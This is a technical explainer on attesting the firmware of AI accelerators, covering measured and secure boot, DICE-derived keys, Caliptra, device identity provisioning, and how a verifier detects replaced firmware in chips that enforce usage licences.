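# Attesting the firmware of AI accelerators with layered device identity and measured boot

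## What firmware attestation is and how a chip boots

Firmware attestation lets a remote party check which firmware a chip is running. Firmware is the updatable low-level code that starts and controls a chip. An AI accelerator, a processor built for training and running AI models, carries several layers of it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) defines attestation more broadly, for any computing device, as establishing that the device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software that nobody has modified without authorization. The Trusted Computing Group is an industry consortium that writes standards for security hardware, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from it.

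The procedure matters most when firmware enforces a rule that the chip's operator doesn't want. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, three of which include firmware-based licensing. A chip under such a licence stops working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews its authorisation. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) acknowledges that an attacker who could load other firmware on the chip would bypass the licensing entirely.

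Building the rule into the silicon closes that route, but nobody can patch a finished chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) roughly estimates that a hardware change would take one to four years to reach all the leading accelerator designs. Chips with the change would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the older generation in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, and chips already in data centres would never get it. Any mistake in the design would also last as long as the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes spreading thousands of small licence-checking blocks across a chip, says that flaws in those blocks could stop legitimate use, though it expects ordinary chip-design practice to keep the risk down. Firmware can be changed much faster, but it depends on the hardware security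 the chip already has.

A third option is to leave the firmware updatable and make every change to it visible. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft out for public review, notes that computing environments are typically updatable and calls for attestation to show when a relevant change occurs, what changed, and whether the change affects the device's security. Visibility is weaker than prevention, because an operator who does not mind being caught can still replace the firmware. It helps only if somebody is watching and can respond, and if the operator cannot forge the record.

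### The cryptography behind the record

A one-way function is easy to compute, but nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. A cryptographic hash function is a one-way function that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is a password or a large firmware image. If a single bit of the image changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second image with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a short identifier for one exact piece of code.

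In attestation, a measurement is a cryptographic hash of code or configuration, taken before the code runs or the configuration takes effect. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) lists what a device would typically report: a hash of the firmware's loadable file, a hash of the configuration file, and the plain values of the fuses, which are one-time switches the manufacturer burns to set a chip's permanent options.

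Hashes alone do not show where a report came from, so a chip also needs a key pair, made up of a private key that its holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that message, but cannot produce one without the private key.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The signer may need a certificate too, and the resulting certificate chain ends in a root certificate that the person or system checking it already has and accepts without further proof. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, uses a chain of five certificates, running from the key that signs the GPU's reports up to NVIDIA's root.

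### From read-only memory to running firmware

When a chip powers on, its working memory holds no program. The processor starts by running code at a fixed address in read-only memory (ROM). The manufacturer sets this code in the silicon, and nobody can change it afterwards. This small boot program prepares just enough hardware to load a larger program into memory from storage or the host computer, then jumps to it. The larger program loads the next one in the same way.

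A simple example is Caliptra, an open-source security block that the CHIPS Alliance maintains for data-centre processors such as CPUs and GPUs. NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy that reviewed the design, describes three pieces of code. A ROM runs when the block comes out of reset and starts the "first mutable code". That code loads the runtime firmware, which then provides security services to the rest of the chip.

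The H100 boots in more steps. In the sequence that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, a small security processor starts from its boot ROM. Once its firmware is running, this processor starts a first image on the GPU's control processor, and that image loads the resource manager that runs the GPU. The driver on the host computer supplies the last two images, so they pass through a machine that the operator may control before they reach the chip. This is one reason the chip has to check them.

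From here on, the example is a simplified accelerator in a data centre. It has fixed boot code in ROM and three layers of updatable firmware on top.

| Stage | Job | Updatable? | What measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Starts the chip and loads layer 0 | No | Nothing |
| Layer 0 | Sets up the hardware and loads layer 1 | Yes | Boot ROM |
| Layer 1 | Control firmware: manages memory and schedules work | Yes | Layer 0 |
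| Layer 2 | Module that enforces a usage limit | Yes | Layer 1 |

Layer 2 counts the chip's computation and stops it when an allowance runs out. No such product exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies this kind of on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

### Secure boot and measured boot

At each handover, the next image is in memory but has not started to run. Secure boot and measured boot differ in what the current stage does at this point.

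Under secure boot, which some sources call verified boot, the current stage checks the manufacturer's signature on the image against a key that the chip already holds. If the check fails, the boot usually halts and an administrator has to investigate (Lacko and Švenda, 2026, *TPMSpy*). Under measured boot, the current stage hashes the image, stores the hash where later code cannot alter it, and continues booting. *Measured Boot Design*, part of the documentation for Trusted Firmware-A, Arm's widely used reference firmware, states that measured boot only records what was present and does not authenticate it. Malicious firmware can therefore take control of a chip that has measured boot alone, but if the chip was designed properly, the firmware cannot remove the hash that an earlier stage took before it ran.

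Secure boot is better than measured boot at keeping out code the manufacturer hasn't signed, but a valid signature shows only that the manufacturer once approved the image. Unless the chip also refuses old versions, a three-year-old release passes as easily as today's. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* describes how an operator could use this to get around a firmware licence, by loading an older, properly signed release from before the licence existed. The check also happens inside the chip and gives outsiders no evidence of its outcome.

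The signature check can also be defeated. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who replace the firmware and then disturb the chip's supply voltage at the moment of the check, so that a device without protection against such glitches accepts the wrong image. A separate measurement of that image would still differ from the expected one, unless the attacker had also disturbed the measurement.

Measured boot has the opposite weakness. It lets anything run, and its record has no effect unless someone asks for it. The two methods therefore work well together, and a chip can use both at the same handover. When signature checking is on, Trusted Firmware-A authenticates each image and then measures it. Lacko and Švenda cite Microsoft Windows as another system that combines the methods.

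Measured boot needs to record configuration as well as code, because the same firmware image can behave very differently if its debugging interface is open or a setting changes the boot path. Trusted Firmware-A therefore also has a category of "critical data", which includes debug settings, security policies, the state of fuses, and the counters that show whether firmware is up to date.

Unlike the later boot stages, the boot ROM has no earlier code to measure it, so its correct behaviour has to be assumed. Engineers call such a component a root of trust. Having the ROM hash itself would not help much, because a ROM made with malicious code could output the hash of a correct one. The Trusted Computing Group likewise holds that a root of trust cannot create meaningful evidence about itself. Somebody outside the chip has to vouch for it, relying ultimately on design reviews, factory audits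 and physical security.

Everything above the ROM forms what the standards call a chain of trust, in which each stage measures the next before starting it. This differs from a certificate chain, which links keys and signers and has no order of execution.

### One report, from chip to decision

Suppose a licensing office renews the example accelerator's usage allowance every month, but only if the chip has accepted firmware. The names for the parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. It is an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the Internet's technical standards.

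The accelerator is the attester. It receives a fresh random number and puts it in an attestation report with the measurements of layers 0, 1 and 2. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The accelerator signs the report with its attestation key, a private key it keeps for this purpose. The standards call the signed measurements "evidence".

The report goes to a verifier, the party that decides whether it meets a policy. The verifier also needs an endorser, usually the manufacturer, to vouch for facts that no measurement can establish. An endorsement might be a certificate for the chip's public key, issued on the understanding that the matching private key exists only inside the chip's hardware. Finally, the verifier needs reference values, the measurements it expects from accepted firmware, which typically also come from the manufacturer.

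The verifier then checks the signature, follows the certificates up to a root it already holds, compares the measurements with the reference values, and issues a signed result. The licensing office is the relying party, and it acts on the result by renewing the allowance or refusing to. The Trusted Computing Group mentions other responses, such as ordering a repair or just writing an entry in an audit log, and leaves the choice to the relying party.

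The result can reach the licensing office by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the accelerator gets the result from the verifier and sends it to the licensing office. It can send the same result to other offices. In the background-check model, the accelerator sends its evidence to the licensing office, which forwards it to a verifier it chooses and gets the result back.

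One organisation may also hold several of these roles, and this matters more than the route. NVIDIA supplies both the root certificate and the reference values for the H100, so an outsider who checks one of these GPUs has to trust NVIDIA on both whether the chip is genuine and which firmware is good.

### The operator replaces layer 1

The operator of the example accelerator replaces the control firmware with a version that never starts the usage limit. At the next boot, the ROM measures layer 0 and gets the usual hash. Layer 0 then measures the new layer 1 and gets a hash that is not on any list. If the chip has secure boot and the image has no valid signature, the boot stops. An older release with a valid signature still boots, and its unfamiliar hash is recorded.

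Layer 1 measures layer 2, so a replaced layer 1 can report any value for layer 2, including the correct hash of a module that is not running. A verifier that checked only layer 2 would then find nothing wrong. The verifier has to work from the bottom up because, in the Trusted Computing Group's layered scheme, trust in any layer depends on the trustworthiness of all the layers before it. If layer 1 fails to match, the verifier cannot rely on the entry for layer 2.

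A mismatch does not prove bad faith, however. The operator may have installed a legitimate update for which the verifier has no reference value yet, and the verifier cannot distinguish the two cases from the hash alone.

A harder problem is that the replacement firmware already controls the chip when the verifier's request arrives. If it could read the attestation key, it could sign a report containing the old hash of layer 1. Designers have two main defences. They can derive the key from the measurements, as DICE does, so that changed firmware gets a different key. Or they can keep the key and the measurements in a separate security component, whose registers firmware can add to but never overwrite. Either way, the hardware has to hold a secret that the replaceable control firmware cannot read.

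## Giving each chip a secret and an identity at manufacture

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) relies on a Unique Device Secret (UDS), a long random number that differs from chip to chip and that replaceable firmware must never read. DICE is the part of the root of trust that reads the UDS at every reset and mixes it with a measurement of layer 0. The chip derives its keys from the result.

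Anyone with a copy of the UDS could repeat that calculation on an ordinary computer. They could put in the measurement of accepted firmware, get the keys the chip would have had, and sign reports that the chip is running that firmware when it isn't. The scheme's security therefore depends on what happens to the UDS in the factory, before the chip has run any firmware.

### What the hardware has to guarantee

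The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets the minimum requirements for the unique device secret (UDS). UDS values must be "uncorrelated and statistically unique", so two chips should never share a secret by chance, and knowing one chip's secret should not help anyone guess another's. No other component may use the UDS as an identifier. The length of the UDS also limits the strength of every key that depends on it, so a 256-bit key derived from a 128-bit UDS is only as hard to guess as the UDS.

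DICE must be the only thing that can read the UDS. Typically a reset opens read access and starts DICE, and a software command closes access once DICE has finished. Access must close before layer 0 starts and stay closed until the next reset, and DICE must erase any traces of the secret from memory. The Trusted Computing Group suggests several mechanisms for restricting access, including read-once memory, a separate secure coprocessor, and circuitry that releases the secret only to instructions inside DICE's own code.

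Most of the protection comes from the order of events. On the example accelerator, an operator who replaces layer 1 gains control only after the lock has closed. Resetting the chip reopens the lock but also returns control to DICE.

Debug ports offer a way around the lock because they let engineers read a chip's memory and registers directly. A DICE chip may open its debug port only at reset, or later when software that runs after DICE instructs it to. While the port is open, any attempt to read the UDS, even by DICE itself, must fail or return an unrelated value such as all zeros. A chip that starts in debug mode therefore derives the wrong keys and cannot prove the identity it has in normal operation.

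### Where the secret comes from

The Trusted Computing Group lets the manufacturer choose how to give each chip its secret. One option is to generate the secret in factory equipment, such as a hardware security module (HSM, a tamper-resistant computer that handles keys), and write it into the chip's fuses. The factory can then test one good random number generator instead of relying on a small one in every chip. But the secret exists outside the chip for a time, and the equipment could keep a copy or write the same value into several chips.

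If the chip generates its own secret, nobody in the factory needs to see it. Under the specification for version 2.1 of Caliptra, the open-source security block for data-centre chips, the factory first sets a request bit (CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*). At power-on, the ROM confirms that the chip is still in its manufacturing state, reads a number from the on-chip random number generator and passes it to the fuse controller. Factory equipment then starts the burning of the fuses. The weak point is the generator, because a faulty or rigged one may produce secrets that look random but can be guessed.

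Version 2.1 also lets the chip combine its own random number with a value from the factory, an option the CHIPS Alliance did not list for version 2.0. If they are combined soundly, an attacker has to know both, so neither a bad generator on the chip nor a compromised machine at the factory would expose the secret by itself.

The secret can also come from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose behaviour depends on tiny, uncontrolled differences between chips. For example, many memory cells settle to the same 0 or 1 at each power-on, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. Because the chip recreates the secret when it needs it, nobody can read it from the fuses of a chip that is switched off. But some cells change their value with temperature and age, so the chip needs stored correction data. If the correction fails, the chip loses its identity.

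A verifier cannot tell from the outside whether a chip's secret was injected or generated on the chip, and so must rely on the word of the manufacturer or of someone who watched the process.

### A fixed or an updatable DICE

The Trusted Computing Group allows a DICE to be either immutable, so that it cannot change once the device leaves manufacturing, or updatable only through a secure process that its manufacturer controls.

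The case for updates is that DICE in a complex processor may depend on other components, and the manufacturer may need to fix a flaw in any of them. If DICE is immutable, a flaw that exposes the UDS lasts as long as the chip. Simple devices can more easily do without updates because they have less code to get wrong.

Nothing measures an updatable DICE, and the standard recommends that an update leave the derived secret unchanged, so a verifier would see the same keys and measurements before and after. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that users must simply trust these updates, and calls the strength of the update process central to a customer's ability to rely on the result.

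Making DICE immutable is an exception to the idea of leaving firmware updatable and making every change visible. If DICE were updatable, a manufacturer could replace it with a version that always reports the accepted hash for layer 0, and a list of accepted measurements would not reveal the change. An immutable DICE is therefore the better choice for convincing an outsider who doesn't fully trust the manufacturer, provided it is small enough to review thoroughly before production.

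### What Caliptra puts in hardware

Caliptra implements DICE in ROM and fixed circuits. The chip's fuses hold the UDS only in encrypted form. At a cold boot (a start from power-off), the hardware decrypts the UDS with a key shared by chips of the same class, derives the first identity from it, and then clears the UDS. The resulting keys stay in a "key vault" that software cannot read. Even the ROM code can refer to these keys only by handles, which let it request a signature without reading the key.

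Opening the debug port on a production chip clears the vault and replaces the UDS with a publicly known test value. The chip returns to normal only after another cold boot. Caliptra also derives later keys partly from the debug state and lists that state in a certificate, so a verifier can see it.

The updatable part consists of two pieces of firmware, which issue certificates for later keys, store measurements from the rest of the chip and answer requests for reports. Both the vendor and the owner have to sign this firmware.

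Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, puts the whole block at about 1.64 million logic gates, roughly 62% of them for cryptography. That is a small addition to an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors. The decryption engine for the fused secrets uses only 15,472 gates.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, and the CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced its 2.1 hardware design on 15 October 2025. The design supports two standard algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for exchanging keys, and protects both against attackers who infer keys from a chip's power use or timing. The specification sets a device's first certificate to expire at the end of the year 9999, so Caliptra's certificates carry an ML-DSA signature alongside a conventional one.

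### The manufacturer's certificate

In Caliptra, the first key the manufacturer certifies is the initial device identity (IDevID). During manufacturing, the ROM derives the IDevID key pair from the UDS and produces a certificate signing request (CSR), which contains the public key and a signature made with the private key. Factory equipment sends the CSR to the vendor's certificate authority, which runs on an HSM connected to the production line and returns a signed certificate. The private key never leaves the chip. NVIDIA's GPUs have an identity key in their fuses for the same purpose.

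The IDevID has to survive every firmware update, so its derivation cannot depend on updatable code. DICE permits this because layer 0 does not have to be updatable. The Trusted Computing Group renamed layer 0 from "first mutable code" to "first measured code" to make that clear. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, notes in its draft specification on device identities that layer 0 in Caliptra corresponds to the ROM. On the example accelerator, however, layer 0 is updatable, so a key derived from it would need a new certificate after each update to that layer.

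A certificate signing request (CSR) proves that its sender holds the private key, but not that the sender is a chip. Somebody with access to the connection between the chip and the certificate authority could submit a CSR for a key of their own and get a genuine vendor certificate for it. The CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that Caliptra 1.0 alone did not rule this out. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of the request, but the project still advises vendors to examine their own production lines for such attacks. Its specification does not cover security during manufacturing.

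### A secret and a certificate from the owner

Another weakness of the IDevID is that its certificate cannot be renewed, even if somebody steals the UDS in the factory or in transit. Caliptra addresses this with "field entropy", random data that the owner has the chip burn into spare fuses on arrival. Starting at the next reset, the chip derives a local device identity (LDevID) from both the UDS and this data, so a thief who has only the UDS cannot work out the new key.

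The owner then records the LDevID and accepts no other identity from that chip. Recording is the risky step because the IDevID signs the LDevID's certificate, and a thief with the UDS can forge that signature. The CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners not to rely on the signature alone and to prevent remote interference during this step. An owner could read the key over a direct cable while the chip is on the bench.

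Field entropy has only two 16-byte slots, so a second-hand buyer may find both used. The scheme also doesn't protect against an attacker who reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example while the chip is away for repair. The programme for an October 2026 industry summit lists a talk by two Microsoft engineers on a way for chips to refresh their identity repeatedly without large fuse storage (CHIPS Alliance, 2026).

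An owner can go further and use its own root key to sign a certificate for the chip. The Open Compute Project gives several reasons to do so. A data centre with chips from many vendors can check them all against one root. If an attacker later breaks into the vendor's certificate authority, the owner's existing certificates remain valid, because the owner relied on the vendor only when issuing them. The owner can also choose which key to certify. If it picks one that depends on a firmware measurement, the certificate stops working when that firmware changes, but works again if the old firmware is restored.

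In the running example, an owner's certificate is of little use to the licensing office because the office suspects the owner. The owner could sign a certificate for a key that it keeps on a laptop rather than in a chip. The office would have to rely on the vendor's certificate or issue its own after checking the chip.

### Provisioning identities over SPDM

Until recently, an owner who wanted to issue certificates needed a separate procedure for each vendor. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a widely used standard for exchanging certificates and measurements with a device, has a command for requesting a certificate signing request. But only the key being certified signs that request, so nothing ties the key to a particular device.

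The Open Compute Project's Device Identity Provisioning specification closes this gap with what it now calls an Attested CSR. The device puts the certificate signing request (CSR) inside a second signed message, along with a fresh random number from the requester and a list of the inputs used to derive the key, such as field entropy or firmware. It signs this outer message with an attestation key that already has a certificate chain.

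The CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* sets out the procedure for a Caliptra device:

1. The owner checks the device using the vendor's certificate, which sits in a read-only slot.
2. The owner sends a random number and asks for an Attested CSR for the LDevID.
3. Caliptra's runtime firmware builds the request and signs it.
4. The owner checks the signature and the random number, then issues a certificate.
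5. The owner writes the certificate into its own slot, and the device accepts it only with the owner's authorisation.

Without that authorisation, an attacker could install false certificates or wear out the device's storage by rewriting it. A separate slot lets a tenant, such as a company that rents the chip, install a certificate under its own root. A licensing office could also install a certificate in a similar way, or keep it on its own server, since a certificate doesn't have to be on the chip to be valid.

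According to the CHIPS Alliance's summit programme, these exchanges currently use SPDM's vendor-defined messages. The Open Compute Project wants them in the standard itself and expects SPDM 1.5 to include them. The programme describes Caliptra only as expected to adopt the specification. The draft specification doesn't cover revocation, so anyone who needs to cancel a certificate has to arrange that separately.

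### Which accelerators contain Caliptra

No manufacturer appears to have confirmed publicly that an AI accelerator ships with Caliptra. In *Caliptra*, an early newsletter article, SemiAnalysis reported that engineers gave the impression that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in all compute, networking and storage-controller chips for their data centres. In *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's infrastructure blog, Bryankel (2025) claims "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but does not name a product. After the 2.1 release, the market-research firm ABI Research wrote that no vendor had yet announced an individual product line, though it expected faster progress in 2026.

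AMD's and Google's own material does not establish whether their accelerators use Caliptra. AMD (2025) advertises "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation" for its MI350 GPUs, which shows that at least one large commercial accelerator supports DICE. But DICE is an open standard, so AMD could have implemented it without Caliptra. For the MI400 series, AMD (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs, but not DICE or Caliptra. Google (2025) lists an "integrated root-of-trust" among the features of its Ironwood AI chip but does not describe the design. NVIDIA uses a proprietary root of trust in its GPUs, according to ABI Research.

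The clearest named product offering Caliptra is a server control chip, Axiado's Trusted Control/Compute Unit, whose family includes Caliptra 1.0 as an option. A verifier checking AI accelerators today will therefore probably have to deal with each vendor's own design, and outsiders cannot inspect most of these designs.

### What a dishonest or breached manufacturer could do

A dishonest or compromised manufacturer could undermine attestation in several ways, some much easier to detect than others.

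| Misconduct | What it allows | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping copies of injected secrets | Signing false reports for real chips | Witnesses in the factory; no test of the chip |
| Giving several chips the same secret | Passing one chip off as another | Comparing the public keys in all certificates |
| Certifying keys that are in no chip | Inventing chips that report accepted firmware | Matching certificates against production records and installed chips |
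| Updating DICE to give false measurements | Hiding replaced firmware | Independent review of every DICE update |
| Building silicon that departs from the published design | Leaking secrets or skipping measurements | Comparing the circuits of sample chips with the design |

Copied secrets are the hardest problem, because a copy leaves no mark on the chip and a forged report is identical to a genuine one. A usage limit built into silicon is easier to inspect. Every chip of one design should have the same circuits, so inspectors can dismantle a few samples to learn something about the rest. Secrets differ from chip to chip, so inspectors can learn nothing from samples about who holds copies. A chip with a built-in limit would still need a secret if outsiders wanted to recognise it remotely.

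Duplicate keys and certificates for nonexistent chips are easier to find, but only if someone outside the company sees the full list of certificates. A public, append-only log could provide that list. Verifiers would accept only certificates that were already in the log, and auditors could compare the number of entries with the number of chips produced. Caliptra's specification does not include such a log.

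Caliptra's openness helps mainly with the design. Outside firms review its circuits, ROM and firmware. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* slides from 2025, major technical decisions need a three-quarters vote of the four founding companies, so one compromised member could not push through such a change alone. But each company integrates the block into its own chips, and the specification does not cover that physical integration, or testing and initialisation after manufacture. Even a clean audit of the design therefore cannot show whether a particular factory copied the secrets.

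Involving several parties could close part of the gap. The manufacturer and the licensing office could each contribute a random number, which the chip would mix with one of its own to form the UDS. Several organisations could also share control of the certificate authority's signing key, so that none of them alone could certify a chip that does not exist. These measures would protect against a thief or a dishonest employee. They would not stop a manufacturer from designing the silicon with a hidden way to read the finished secret, and to detect that, the office would still need to examine the chips.

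## Deriving keys that change with each firmware layer

DICE combines a chip's UDS with the measurement of layer 0 to produce a second secret, the Compound Device Identifier (CDI), which it passes to layer 0. If layer 0 changes, so do the CDI and every key derived from it. Despite its name, the CDI is kept secret from outsiders, who see only public keys and certificates.

### Two formulas for the first derived secret

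The Trusted Computing Group gives two formulas for the CDI:

`CDI = H(UDS || H(layer 0))`

`CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(layer 0))`

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, so H(layer 0) is the measurement of layer 0. The symbol || joins two pieces of data end to end. HMAC is a standard way to hash a message with a secret key, which here is the UDS. The manufacturer may choose either formula because nobody outside the chip has to repeat the calculation.

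The UDS must stay secret even from someone who has the CDI and knows the measurement, which anyone with a copy of the firmware can compute. Both formulas are one-way, but HMAC has a larger safety margin. The Trusted Computing Group rates the security strength of an HMAC as equal to the output length of its hash, and that of a plain hash as about half its output length. With SHA-256, that is 256 bits for HMAC and 128 for the plain hash, and each additional bit doubles the work of an attack. The standard also requires the formula to preserve the strength of the UDS, so under these ratings a manufacturer with a 256-bit UDS would need a longer hash, such as SHA-512, to use the plain-hash formula.

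The lower rating reflects the work of finding any two inputs with the same hash, which is easier than recovering a secret from its hash. A plain hash may therefore protect the UDS better than its rating indicates. But with plain SHA-256, someone who knows the hash of a secret followed by a message can add to the message and compute the new hash without knowing the secret. HMAC prevents this by hashing twice, with the key in both rounds. This attack would not produce another valid CDI, because every measurement has the same length, but a designer who uses HMAC doesn't have to rely on the fixed length.

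The measurement can also cover hardware state and configuration that affect how layer 0 runs. NVIDIA's GPUs similarly derive the attestation key from a fused secret and firmware measurements, according to Gu and colleagues.

### From one layer to the next

Layer 0 then treats layer 1 much as DICE treated layer 0, using its own secret in place of the UDS. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), a draft, describes the same step for every later layer. On the example accelerator, layer 0 does the following:

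1. It measures layer 1, which is in memory but has not started.
2. It combines its own secret with that measurement to derive layer 1's secret, and computes a key pair from the result.
3. It signs a certificate that contains layer 1's public key and measurement.
4. It erases its own secret and private key.
5. It starts layer 1 and passes on the new secret and the certificate.

Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, which fills in many details that the standard leaves open, applies almost the same procedure to DICE itself. DICE derives a key pair directly from the UDS, uses it to sign the certificate for layer 0's key, and then destroys the private half. The manufacturer certifies the public half in the factory, so the certificate chain runs from the manufacturer to the UDS key, then to layer 0's key, and on up the layers. These keys sign only certificates. The last one certifies a separate attestation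 key, which signs the reports.

Erasing the old secret is essential. If replacement firmware in layer 1 could read layer 0's secret, it could combine that secret with the original layer 1's measurement and derive the original layer 1's keys. Google's profile also forbids a layer from offering later layers any service that uses its secret, since firmware could misuse the service without seeing the secret. A program that must keep running after it starts others, such as a hypervisor running several operating systems, must protect its secret from everything it starts.

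Each stage also has to start the same copy of the next layer that it measured. *DICE⋆* (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) explains that if DICE measured one copy of layer 0 and then ran another, an attacker could swap the firmware between the two steps. DICE therefore has to load the image into memory, measure it there and jump to that copy.

Chips often have no reliable clock while they boot, so Google's profile suggests giving certificates created during boot a start date of 22 March 2018, when the Trusted Computing Group published its DICE specification, and no real expiry date. A verifier therefore can't tell from a certificate's dates when the chip booted, and has to rely on the fresh random number in the report.

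Some chips cannot derive the same keys again at every boot and still comply with FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The standard requires keys to come from an approved random bit generator, and these chips cannot restart theirs from the same seed each time. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that such a chip generate its key once and store it, for example encrypted under a second key that depends on the CDI. After a firmware change, the chip derives a different second key and cannot decrypt the stored one.

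### The calculation with small numbers

A toy function shows how a change spreads through the layers:

`next = (10 × secret + measurement) mod 97`

"Mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the example accelerator has a UDS of 42 and its three firmware layers have the measurements 15, 23 and 8. For layer 0, 10 × 42 + 15 is 435, which leaves a remainder of 47. Layer 0 puts 47 and the measurement 23 into the same function and computes 8 for layer 1. Layer 1 then computes 88 for layer 2 in the same way.

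| Chip and firmware | UDS | Layer 0's secret | Layer 1's secret | Layer 2's secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original firmware | 42 | 47 | 8 | 88 |
| Layer 1's measurement changed from 23 to 24 | 42 | 47 | 9 | 1 |
| Second chip, original firmware | 43 | 57 | 11 | 21 |

When the operator replaces layer 1, layer 0 keeps its secret, but the secrets of layers 1 and 2 change. Layer 2's code is unchanged and still has the measurement 8, but its secret changes because it depends on everything below it. The second chip runs the same firmware as the first but ends with 21 instead of 88 because its UDS is different.

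The toy function is not one-way. Anyone who knows layer 0's secret and measurement can recover the UDS, 42, by subtracting 15 from 47, multiplying by 68 and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. An attacker could also hide the change to layer 1 by choosing a new layer 2 with the measurement 95, which brings the last secret back to 88. Neither attack works against a real chip, because HMAC and SHA-256 are one-way.

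### A known key or a reported hash

The change to layer 1 can show up in two ways, depending on what the verifier already knows.

Suppose the licensing office recorded the public key belonging to the secret 88 while the chip was running accepted firmware. After the change, layer 2 has the secret 1, so it cannot compute the old private key or produce a signature that matches the office's record. The office can therefore detect the change without checking any hashes. A signature that does match is evidence that the whole stack is unchanged, since only the original chip with all three original layers should be able to derive the private key.

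This check is simple but hard to use for many chips. Every chip has its own key for each firmware version, so an office with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 records for a single version, and a legitimate update would make them useless. The measurements are much easier to manage because they are the same on every chip with the same firmware and configuration.

Suppose the office has no record of the chip's keys and relies on the manufacturer's root certificate. Layer 0 is unchanged and still works correctly. It measures the replacement layer 1, derives a key from the secret 9, and signs a certificate that contains that key and the measurement 24. Every signature in the chain is valid, and the chain ends at the manufacturer's root. The replacement firmware can also sign the office's random number. Only the measurement in the certificate reveals the change, because it is 24 and the office expects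 23.

An office that checked only the certificate chain would therefore accept this chip. The mistake is easy to make because people are used to certificates that prove identity. A web browser, for example, checks that a website's certificate is valid and belongs to the right address, but not which software the server runs. In DICE, a valid chain shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip. To find out whether the firmware is acceptable, the verifier also has to compare the measurement in each certificate with a reference value.

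The replaced layer 1 cannot easily hide the 24. It may have a copy of the original layer 1's certificate, which is public, but it doesn't have the matching private key. It also cannot issue itself a better certificate, because layer 0 has erased the key that would sign it. It can still misreport layer 2, so the office checks from the bottom up.

How a change to layer 0 shows up depends on which key the manufacturer certifies. In Google's profile, the manufacturer certifies a key that depends only on the UDS. In the design Tao and colleagues implemented, the manufacturer certifies a "DeviceID" key, which layer 0 derives from the CDI.

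| Replaced layer | Manufacturer certified the UDS key | Manufacturer certified layer 0's key |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | Valid chain with an altered hash | No valid chain for the new key |
| Layer 1 | Valid chain with an altered hash | Valid chain with an altered hash |
| Layer 2 | Valid chain with an altered hash | Valid chain with an altered hash |

Certifying layer 0's key lets the verifier detect a replaced layer 0 without reading a hash, but it makes layer 0 harder to update, because each update changes the key and requires a new certificate. Tao and colleagues expect layer 0 to stay the same for the device's lifetime in most deployments. Google's arrangement suits the example accelerator better because its layer 0 is updatable.

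### What the certificate has to disclose

For a comparison to be possible, the certificate has to present its measurements in a form that the verifier can read. The Trusted Computing Group defines one called DiceTcbInfo, an extension to the common X.509 certificate format. TCB stands for "trusted computing base", the parts of a system on which its security depends. The July 2026 draft lists these fields:

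| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `vendor`, `model` | Who created the measurement, and the product name |
| `layer`, `index`, `type` | The DICE layer, which of several similar components it is, and what kind of measurement this is |
| `version` | The firmware's release name or number |
| `svn` | The security version number, a counter used to reject older releases |
| `fwids` | One or more hashes of firmware or settings, with the hash function used |
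| `flags`, `flagsMask` | States such as debug or recovery mode, and which of these flags have a meaning |
| `vendorInfo` | Other state in a format that the vendor chooses |
| `integrityRegisters` | Named hashes, for example for a series of events during boot |

The certificate format makes every field optional, but the draft requires DiceTcbInfo to include anything whose change would change the CDI behind the certified key, unless it is physically unchangeable on the device. The draft also requires the CDI to change whenever a reported value changes.

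Debug mode, for example, needs to both change layer 1's secret and appear in the certificate. If opening the debug port changed the secret but the certificate contained only the firmware's hash, the chip would have a new key with a valid certificate and an accepted hash, and the verifier could not tell that somebody might be reading the chip's memory. If the certificate reported debug mode but the setting did not affect the secret, the chip would have the same key with the port open or closed. Its operator could save a certificate from a boot with the port closed, open the port, and present the old certificate with signatures from the same key.

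Google's profile makes one exception to this rule by allowing "hidden inputs", an optional 64-byte value that affects the CDI but appears in no certificate. A manufacturer might use it to give a device new keys when it changes hands. A verifier that had recorded the old key would then receive a different key with the same measurements, and the certificate would not include the reason for the change. The measurements would still be reliable, so hidden inputs mainly cause problems for verifiers that rely on known keys.

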